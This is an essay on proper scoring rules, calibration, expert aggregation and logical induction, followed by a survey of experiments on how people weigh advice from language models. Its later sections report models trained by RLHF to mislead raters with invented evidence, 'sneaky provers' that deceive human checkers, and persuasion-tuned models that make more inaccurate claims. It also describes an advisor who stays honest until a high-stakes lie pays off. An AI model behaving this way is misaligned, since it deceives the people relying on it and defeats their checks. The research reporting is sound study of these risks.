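A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by stating the probability she believes. The best-known proper rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

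Suppose the surveyor privately thinks that a roof has an 80 percent chance of lasting.

| Figure she states | Penalty if the roof lasts | Penalty if it fails | Penalty she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

If an advisor believes an event has probability q and states p, her expected penalty under a squared-error rule is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest when p = q. Penalizing the absolute difference between forecast and outcome would instead reward exaggeration. An advisor who believes the probability is 80 percent would expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying so, but only 0.20 for saying 100 percent.

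Foster and Hart (2026) explain in *Proper Calibeating* that the average Brier score of a long record is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score measures how far each stated probability is from the share of cases given that probability that came true. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases given the same probability. Lower scores are better. The table compares three surveyors who judge the same roofs, half of which last.

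| Surveyor | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 100% or 0% and is always right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Says 100% or 0% and is right 80% of the time | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One says 100 percent on rainy days and 0 percent on dry days, and the other always says 50 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second doesn't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. The overconfident surveyor is badly calibrated but more useful than the second forecaster, because she distinguishes good roofs from bad ones.

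A receiver can also correct the advisor's overconfidence without knowing anything about roofs. Whenever she says 100 percent, the receiver forecasts the share of her earlier "100 percent" roofs that lasted, which soon settles near 80 percent. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating". They prove that, for any sequence of forecasts and outcomes, the corrected forecasts' score is about as good in the long run as her refinement score, here 0.16. The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to (ln t)/t after t forecasts. The same method would work for the outputs of a heuristic estimator, which Christiano and colleagues say need not be calibrated.

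### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can be almost perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can, over enough forecasts, bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever the outcomes are.

He can't do this without randomness, because the weather could always go against his forecast, with rain whenever he puts the chance of rain below 50 percent and sunshine whenever he puts it at 50 percent or more.

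In a simple version of the random method, the forecaster uses only round figures, such as 0, 10 and 20 percent, and tracks the error for each. Suppose it has rained too often on his 40 percent days and too rarely on his 50 percent days. He chooses between those two figures at random. If it rains, the error at 40 percent may grow, but the error at 50 percent may shrink, and a dry day has the opposite effects. He sets the odds so that the expected effects nearly cancel whether or not it rains. He can always find two such neighbouring figures, or one with no error, because it can't rain too rarely on days when he said 0 percent or too often on days when he said 100 percent.

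The forecaster's opponent may know the method and every past forecast, but not the result of today's random choice. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, note that with several randomized strategies the calibration error over T forecasts shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and they prove that this rate cannot be improved in general. Making a hundred times as many forecasts thus lowers the guaranteed bound on the error tenfold.

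More elaborate tests of the same kind don't solve the problem. According to *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, a consultant who knows in advance which tests his forecasts must pass can pass all of them, whatever the outcomes turn out to be. This holds even if the tests include every calibration test a computer could run, although no computer could then carry out his method.

Foster and Hart argue in *Calibeating* that a test of expertise should use the Brier score, because an uninformed forecaster can match an expert's calibration but not her ability to sort cases. Receivers still have to compare advisors on the same questions. If 98 percent of the roofs in a new estate last ten years, anyone who always says 98 percent gets a Brier score of about 0.02, which is far better than the score of an excellent surveyor who specialises in doubtful roofs.

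Acting on calibrated forecasts does little harm over a long sequence, even though the forecasts may be useless. In their 2026 paper, Foster and Hart show that for any decision, a suitably chosen calibration score equals the regret of someone who acts on the forecasts. Her regret is how much more she could have gained by replacing her usual response to each forecast value with the response that turned out best. If the forecasts are calibrated, she has almost no regret, so she does about as well as she would have by ignoring them and taking the best single act throughout.

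### Paying for an honest answer

Scoring rules can also help with questions whose full answer nobody will ever work out. Pablo Azar and Silvio Micali showed how in *Rational proofs* (2012). In an ordinary interactive proof about a lamp with 300 switches, an honest prover had to add up some 10⁹⁰ terms. In a rational proof, the advisor simply states the fraction p of switch settings that light the lamp. The receiver picks one setting at random, tries it, and pays her

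$1,000 × (1 − (p − x)²),

where x is 1 if the lamp lights and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes that a third of the settings work, she expects about $778 for saying so but only $750 for saying "half". The receiver has tried one setting out of 2³⁰⁰ and has followed no reasoning at all. Azar and Micali proved that a single message is enough in this way for any problem that consists of counting solutions, provided that each proposed solution is easy to check.

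An advisor whose heuristic argument puts the fraction at about a third would earn nearly the full amount here, though the same argument was no use in the interactive proof. If the true fraction is one third and she says 34 percent, she loses about 4 cents. Such a small penalty also makes the scheme weak when precision matters, since she has almost no reason to work out the next decimal place.

The payment keeps the advisor honest only if she can't gain more by lying than she loses in payment. At the same rate, a surveyor who is 80 percent confident but reports 100 percent loses $40 on average, so a seller could get her to lie by paying her $50. Unlike a proof verifier, the scheme also can't protect the receiver from an advisor's honest mistakes. Azar and Micali assume that the prover can compute the right answer, but a real advisor may have only her best guess.

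### Guarantees that need no trust

Suppose a receiver has ten advisors, knows nothing about their motives or competence, and will face 1,000 questions, learning the answer after each one. Computer scientists have known since Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's work in the late 1980s that the receiver can do almost as well as the best advisor without knowing in advance which one that is.

1. The receiver starts with equal weights for all the advisors.
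2. For each question, it uses the weighted average of their estimates.
3. When the answer arrives, it gives each advisor a loss between 0 and 1, such as the Brier penalty, and multiplies her weight by e^(−η × loss).

With η = 0.136, an advisor who makes the worst possible mistake keeps about 87 percent of her weight, and one who is exactly right keeps all of it.

To see why this works, follow the total weight. It can't fall below the weight of the best advisor, which falls slowly because she loses little. But whenever the receiver itself does badly, the advisors who misled it must have had much of the weight, so the total falls quickly. Putting the two facts together gives

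receiver's total loss − best advisor's total loss ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

for N advisors and T questions. The best choice of η makes the right-hand side √((T/2) ln N). For 10 advisors and 1,000 questions, that is about 34. The proof needs the loss from an averaged estimate to be no greater than the average of the advisors' losses, which is true of squared error. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi prove the bound in their textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006).

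Over 1,000 questions, a loss of 34 is 0.034 per question. Over 100,000 questions, the total would be larger, but the loss per question would be only about 0.003. Having a thousand advisors would raise the bound for 1,000 questions only from 34 to 59. This allowance for extra advisors matters because a large crowd will usually contain someone with a lucky record. If 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one gets all ten right.

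The receiver can also count its own unaided guess as one of the ten advisors. Its total loss over the whole sequence is then at most 34 more than if it had ignored the other nine, even if they conspire and know its method.

As an example of this protection, suppose the receiver has only one advisor and otherwise says 50 percent to everything, for a loss of 0.25 per question. The advisor answers 1,000 questions with certainty, getting the first 500 right and the other 500 wrong. With the weights tuned for two sources, she gives about 167 wrong answers before the receiver trusts its own guess as much as hers. The receiver's total loss is about 248, compared with 250 if it had never listened, so her wrong answers erased nearly everything it had gained from her good advice.

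This guarantee is useful only if no single question matters too much. If wrong answers involve larger sums, the receiver has to rescale its losses so that the largest possible one counts as 1, and it may not be able to afford 34 losses of that size. The bound also compares the receiver only with the best of the ten advisors, so if all ten are poor, the receiver will do poorly too.

### Heuristics as traders

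Ordinary probability theory is poorly suited to receivers who learn from mathematical arguments. A coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of any consequence of a statement as of the statement itself. If some distant digit of π is 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so such a reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Good's theorem assumes a reasoner of this kind, who has nothing to learn from a proof.

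*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner who is uncertain about mathematics and learns over time which ways of guessing work. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30 percent means that traders can buy or sell the share for 30 cents. The traders are computer programs, each following some rule for spotting mispriced statements. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another.

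Suppose the reasoner forever prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the proof has appeared, every share is worth $1, so her profits grow without limit, although she never risked more than a fixed amount. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the market if her possible losses are bounded but her possible gains are not. They calculate these gains and losses by valuing her shares in every way consistent with the theorems proved so far.

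A trader can profit even from statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose we can prove that at least one of two statements is true, but can't prove either one separately. A reasoner sells shares that pay $1 if the statement is true, and a trader buys ten shares in one statement at 20 cents each and ten in the other at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once someone proves that at least one of the statements is true, her shares are worth at least $10. If the reasoner keeps offering those prices, she can exploit it.

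A logical inductor is a reasoner that no trader can exploit, where traders are programs that run reasonably fast (in polynomial time). Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one exists and give an algorithm for it. The algorithm adds traders over time and gives each a limited budget. Each day it sets prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing, however the undecided statements turn out. A trader that bets badly loses its budget and therefore its influence. A trader with a good heuristic would grow rich if the prices didn't reflect that heuristic, so the prices have to reflect it.

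A logical inductor learns many patterns long before it could prove them. If a program's outputs always stay within a certain range, the inductor comes to expect this. If the digits of π have no pattern that a fast program could find, it learns to assign a probability of about 10 percent to the claim that a distant digit is 7.

Its probabilities also converge, whatever order the theorems arrive in. If the price of a statement swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60. The programs in Demski's earlier argument lack this advantage, because a malicious person could keep their probabilities swinging by choosing which proofs to give them.

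But these guarantees hold only in the long run. A trader whose profits are bounded doesn't count as exploiting a logical inductor, so the inductor can make any finite number of mistakes, and the theorem gives no time by which they will stop. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A receiver that needs an answer soon gets less from it than from weighted averaging, which has a bound for a definite number of questions.

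### What a clean record leaves open

Suppose a receiver checks 1,000 randomly chosen answers from an advisor and finds no mistakes. If her error rate were 0.3 percent, the chance of finding none would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The receiver can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that her error rate is no higher than about 0.3 percent. The calculation doesn't depend on how she reasons, so it works equally well for a surveyor, a number theorist or a program.

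An advisor's record applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the ones the receiver checked. A surveyor who made no mistakes about slate roofs in one town may know little about thatch. Customers may also bring an advisor harder questions once she has a reputation, in which case her earlier record no longer describes her current work.

Even for similar questions, an error rate of 0.3 percent may be too high. If a mistake does 1,000 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the receiver can tolerate an error rate of about 0.1 percent, and would need about 3,000 checks without a mistake to establish it. Showing that mistakes are rarer than one in a million would take about three million. Decisions with such high stakes are rare, so a receiver that faces one in its life will seldom have a comparable set of past cases.

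Some answers never become known. A number theorist may have an excellent record on conjectures that have since been settled, but those were probably easier than the ones still open. Anyone who relies on her opinion about the twin prime conjecture has to assume that her judgement carries over to harder problems. The receiver's own choices can also hide answers. If the couple reject every house whose roof the surveyor doubts, they never find out how many of those roofs would have lasted.

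An advisor who can tell which questions are tests may also answer those carefully and use the others for her own ends. In that case, 1,000 clean checks are evidence only about how she answers tests. The receiver can prevent this by collecting all her answers first and then choosing at random which to check. The 0.3 percent bound then also covers the unchecked answers in the same batch.

Random checks catch frequent liars much more reliably than occasional ones. If the receiver checks one answer in ten, an advisor who lies 50 times has about a 0.5 percent chance of never being caught, but one who lies once has a 90 percent chance. A penalty more than ten times what she gains from the lie can deter her, unless the lie itself would make it impossible to punish her.

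The hardest case is an advisor who plans to tell the truth until a question is important enough to lie about. Until then, she gives the same answers as an honest advisor would, so under Bayes' rule even 10,000 correct answers don't change the relative probability of the two types. The receiver can still limit how much depends on any single answer, for instance by splitting a large decision into smaller ones and waiting for the result of each.

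## What happens when people and models receive such advice

Every protection described so far requires the receiver to examine reasons, allow for how the advisor chose them, hear an opponent or keep track of a record. Researchers have recently tested how well people do this when the advisor is a language model, and in a few cases how well other language models do it.

### Advice with and without reasons

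Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 189 people in Britain six everyday dilemmas, such as whether a man who has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 should sell it online for $300 instead. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice, which favoured the selfish option for some participants and the generous one for others. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants believed it came from a philosopher with a PhD. On a 100-point scale, people who read selfish advice gave answers roughly 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. The supposed author made no detectable difference to their answers, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI.

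In a second experiment, 490 people first asked questions of a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to be either very useful or useless. When one person asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless version at −33 and the useful one at 38. Everyone then read one of the passages from the first experiment, which the researchers presented as AdviceAI's latest answer. Participants' judgements moved by 18.5 points on average, and those who had used the useless version moved about as far as those who had used the useful one.

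These people did not use the advisor's record the way safe deference requires. The record was only three answers long, though, and the final advice looked sensible. After reading it, participants who had seen the useless version raised their rating of AdviceAI to about 0. They may have judged the latest advice by its content and seen no need to consider the earlier answers.

In a third experiment, the model's good reasons for its recommendation persuaded people no more than giving no reasons did, although one would expect them to help if this is so. Absurd reasons seemed to put people off. *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, had a similar result. Participants accepted moral advice that came with reasons no more readily than advice that didn't, whether they believed it came from a chatbot or from a moral advisor.

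Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each answer separately and defer to it if it seems good enough. Moral dilemmas have no agreed solutions, so these experiments can't show whether the advice made anyone's judgement worse. But an adversary could easily mislead such a receiver, since the advice would only have to avoid sounding absurd.

### Explanations for false claims

Giving reasons may add little to advice about a moral dilemma because most people already know the arguments for, say, keeping a promise, whereas an explanation of a factual claim can give readers new facts.

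Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested this with news headlines and trivia. Each of 1,192 Americans rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise the rating. The feedback was wrong about half the time. Some people saw only a label, "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. GPT-3 had written reasons for both sides by completing "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for every statement.

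A wrong label without a reason raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by about 1.7. Adding a reason moved belief further in the wrong direction, by 0.3 points for false headlines and 0.7 for true ones.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest explanations did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), which summarises the version presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, highlights this result. The result is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because the rating scale limits how far people can move. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point when an honest explanation confirms it, but can move down three when a deceptive one contradicts it. Deceptive explanations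 could therefore cause larger changes without being better arguments. The researchers also had not planned this comparison in advance. The comparison between wrong labels with and without reasons has neither problem.

Participants believed a false headline less, by about 0.35 points, when the deceptive explanation would not have established the label even if the explanation were true. This protection applied only to false headlines, and it doesn't work against an advisor who argues validly from false premises. Participants who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were no harder to deceive. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

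One of the printed trivia examples treats the claim that a plane's black box is black as true and labels the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so the answer is reversed either in the printed example or in the experiment itself. The results above come from the headlines, not the trivia, but any experiment with "known" answers depends on those answers being correct.

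### One advisor or two

The people who read GPT-3's explanations saw only one side of each claim. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared a single AI advisor with two opposed ones in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They wanted judges who already had strong views, so from 650 candidates they chose 34 who accepted the mainstream science on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed 121 claims about matters such as how well different masks work, which experts had checked against journal articles.

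Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were, then went through three rounds of discussion and answered again. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In others, a single copy argued for a side assigned by the researchers, which was right about half the time.

The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with two advisors and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with one. Judges with two advisors were also better calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335 for judges with one. Always answering "50 percent" would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges with one advisor did.

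Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream judges and sceptics, so prior belief made little difference there. But the single advisor lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges from 63.4 to 55.9 percent and raised that of sceptics from 59.3 to 64.3 percent. Debate's advantage over the single advisor was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, and the smaller advantage could easily be due to chance. Each group had only 34 people, who judged several claims each, so the difference between the groups may not hold for other people.

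The sessions with one advisor show in detail how a receiver fares when it hears one side.

| The advisor argued for | The judge's first answer | Sessions | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| The truth | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
| The false answer | Right | 140 | 49.3% |
| The false answer | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

When the advisor argued against a correct answer, half the judges gave it up, as did three in five of the mainstream judges (third row). This is rather little resistance, whereas Rahman and colleagues suggest that people often resist an advisor who disagrees with them.

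The comparison in the table also depends on the assigned sides. Judges were right in 84 percent of sessions when the advisor argued for the truth and in 37 percent when it didn't. At those rates, a single advisor who was right about 70 percent of the time would have helped them as much as the debate did. An advisor who argues for falsehoods half the time is a fair model of an adversary, but a pessimistic one of a surveyor or a chatbot that tries to answer correctly.

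In a second study, language models judged the debates. Models instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 percent of the time. Models without such instructions were right 69.8 percent of the time, about the same as the human judges. This is encouraging for using models as receivers, but the claims rest on published articles that may have been in the models' training data. Some of the models' accuracy could come from having been trained on the answers, which wouldn't help with a question that is new to everyone.

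### Checking an advisor who is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied an advisor that picks its own answers and is mostly right. They gave 106 British freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and then stated a final probability. They knew GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

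The model was right about 36 of the 48 questions, so someone who accepted all its answers would have been right 75 percent of the time. After about 16 hours of research each, the freelancers without the list were right 74 percent of the time, and those with it 73 percent.

This supports one part of the case for deference. The freelancers knew very little about these subjects, and listening to an advisor with a decent record made them far more accurate than guessing would have. But their research didn't protect them from the advisor's mistakes. On average, they became more confident in the advisor's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right.

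Several of them explained that they had looked for something that contradicted the model, found nothing, and concluded that it must be right. Finding no contrary evidence does support an answer if the search would probably have turned up a mistake, but here it often would not have. Experts looked at the research questions for the twelve answers that GPT-4 got wrong, and thought that only 39 percent of the questions would point a non-expert towards the truth.

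The rise in confidence is also suspicious because a calibrated judge can't expect research to make her more confident on average. The freelancers' confidence rose for both right and wrong answers. Some of the rise may be a proper correction, if they had trusted the model too little at first. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits existing beliefs.

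In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people freely questioned a model about similar problems. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, while the people who questioned it were right 69 percent of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Others first read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers. They were right 73 percent of the time, which is not clearly different from the model's 75 percent. The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that these paired arguments did help when the model was wrong. That fits the COVID-19 results, where hearing both sides mainly stopped people from being talked out of the truth.

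Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who consulted a language model did better on hard questions than either the people or the model alone. They partly credited the participants' cross-examination of the model. Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that on factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model, an average of 4.5 compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Easier questions may simply have needed fewer messages. But the same pattern would also appear if people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise gave the model's. That policy does better than either the person or the model alone as long as each can correctly answer questions the other can't. Once the model can correctly answer every question the person can, the policy amounts to deferring to the model.

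They also knew of no published test in which human judges using a protocol did better than judges who simply heard a leading model argue for its chosen answer. Most of the studies that favour debate assigned the advisor a side. In one of these, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges agreed more often with a stronger single advisor and were less accurate as a result.

These experiments used only questions whose answers experts had verified, because the judges could not be scored otherwise. That makes the tasks easier than many on which people want advice. GPT-4o could cite relevant sources when it argued about COVID-19, and a freelancer with enough time and training could have found the right rule of contract law. Neither the student who asks about twin primes nor the number theorist has such a source to consult.

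### How the number of claims persuades

Separate research has tested how far AI systems can change people's minds when instructed to. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. They measured how much more these people agreed with a position afterwards than people who had no such conversation.

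Researchers gave models eight instructions for persuading people, including ones to tell stories or to appeal to the other person's moral values. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, the more checkable claims a model made, the more persuasive it was.

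The same instruction made the models less accurate. When told to supply facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent otherwise. With the combination of model, training and instruction estimated to be most persuasive, the average conversation contained 22 claims, of which 30 percent, or six or seven, were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the average was under 6 claims, of which 16 percent, or about one, were inaccurate.

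False claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up its information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce many facts makes false claims because it runs out of true ones.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a later project, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with skilled people, including 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI systems did. The debaters then trained against the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. This raised their effect by only about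 one point, which could be due to chance.

The AI systems' advantage over the trained debaters fell to zero when the researchers held them to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The AI systems normally wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. With the length and speed limits, the number of checkable claims the AI systems made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

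A receiver who allowed for selection would not have reacted this way. An AI system told to argue for one side can produce 37 claims for a good policy or a bad one, so the number of claims depends more on how fast it writes than on the policy's merits. People found the AI's case weaker when it had to write slowly, even though the merits of each policy were the same. They behaved like the receiver who took the selected digits at face value. Their reaction was understandable, because nobody had told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine, or what instructions it had.

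People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the partner had lied or made things up. They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that accuracy will depend more on whoever builds and runs the system than on the audience. The safety of a receiver who takes claims at face value therefore depends on the advisor's honesty.

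The last experiment also found effects on how much money people gave. In it, 18 professional fundraisers and an AI system each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on a neutral subject, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the influence wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A single conversation therefore does limited lasting damage to someone's opinions, but the fading doesn't help a person who has to vote or sign a contract the same afternoon. Nobody knows yet what happens to people who have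 such conversations every week.

These experiments measured agreement with policies, which have no verified answers, so a shift of 13 points could be an improvement or a mistake. The participants had also agreed to discuss politics with a stranger for money, and many people would have stopped reading if they had come across the same arguments in ordinary life.

### Training models to give better advice

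Developers commonly train chatbots by having people rate their answers and rewarding the kind of answer that people approve of. If the raters can't tell which answers are correct, this rewards answers that look correct. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues demonstrated a version of the problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models on questions about long reading passages and on programming problems. A program that stood in for a human rater scored the reading answers, and simple automated tests scored the programming ones. People who had only a few minutes per answer then judged the models' work from before and after this training. The models hardly got better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programming problems. Without being told to deceive, the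 models had learned to defend wrong answers on the reading questions by picking out or inventing supporting evidence.

In the 2025 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately produced a similar effect in larger models. They trained a program to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least a dozen replies, and only the one with the highest prediction was sent, which is a form of cherry-picking. With openly available models, this made the conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. When the researchers instead trained the models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, accuracy rose by almost 5 points and persuasiveness didn't change.

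Ordinary commercial training can have larger effects. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI does not publish enough about its training for outsiders to tell why. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy doesn't always hold, though. In the 2026 experiments, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

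One can also train a model to give advice that people can check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with primary-school math word problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to follow. They then added a smaller model, the verifier, to judge whether solutions were correct. They rewarded the larger model for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it acted as a helpful prover and with wrong ones when it acted as a sneaky prover. As the verifier learned from the attempts to fool it, both provers had to adapt.

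As training progressed, people with little time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so a model that can write clearly for a small verifier can also learn to deceive a person. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained for correctness alone. Some loss of accuracy may be acceptable to a receiver who needs to check the work, but a receiver who only wants the right answer would be better off with the more accurate model, if they had some other reason to trust it.

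In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Neil Band and colleagues taught a model to include statements of confidence in its text, such as an estimate that something is 70 percent likely. A simulated reader then used the text to assign probabilities to the answers to related questions. The researchers scored those probabilities with a proper scoring rule and rewarded the model for their accuracy, which is a better target than the reader's approval. Both simulated and human readers made better calibrated forecasts from this model's text than from the text of models trained only to be factual, with about the same accuracy.

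The models in all three 2024 projects were weak compared with the systems of 2026. Both remedies also need questions with known answers. Kirchner's team needed the answers to reward the helpful prover, and Band's team needed them to score the reader. A developer can train a model on settled questions and hope that it stays clear and calibrated on open ones, but neither project could test whether it would.
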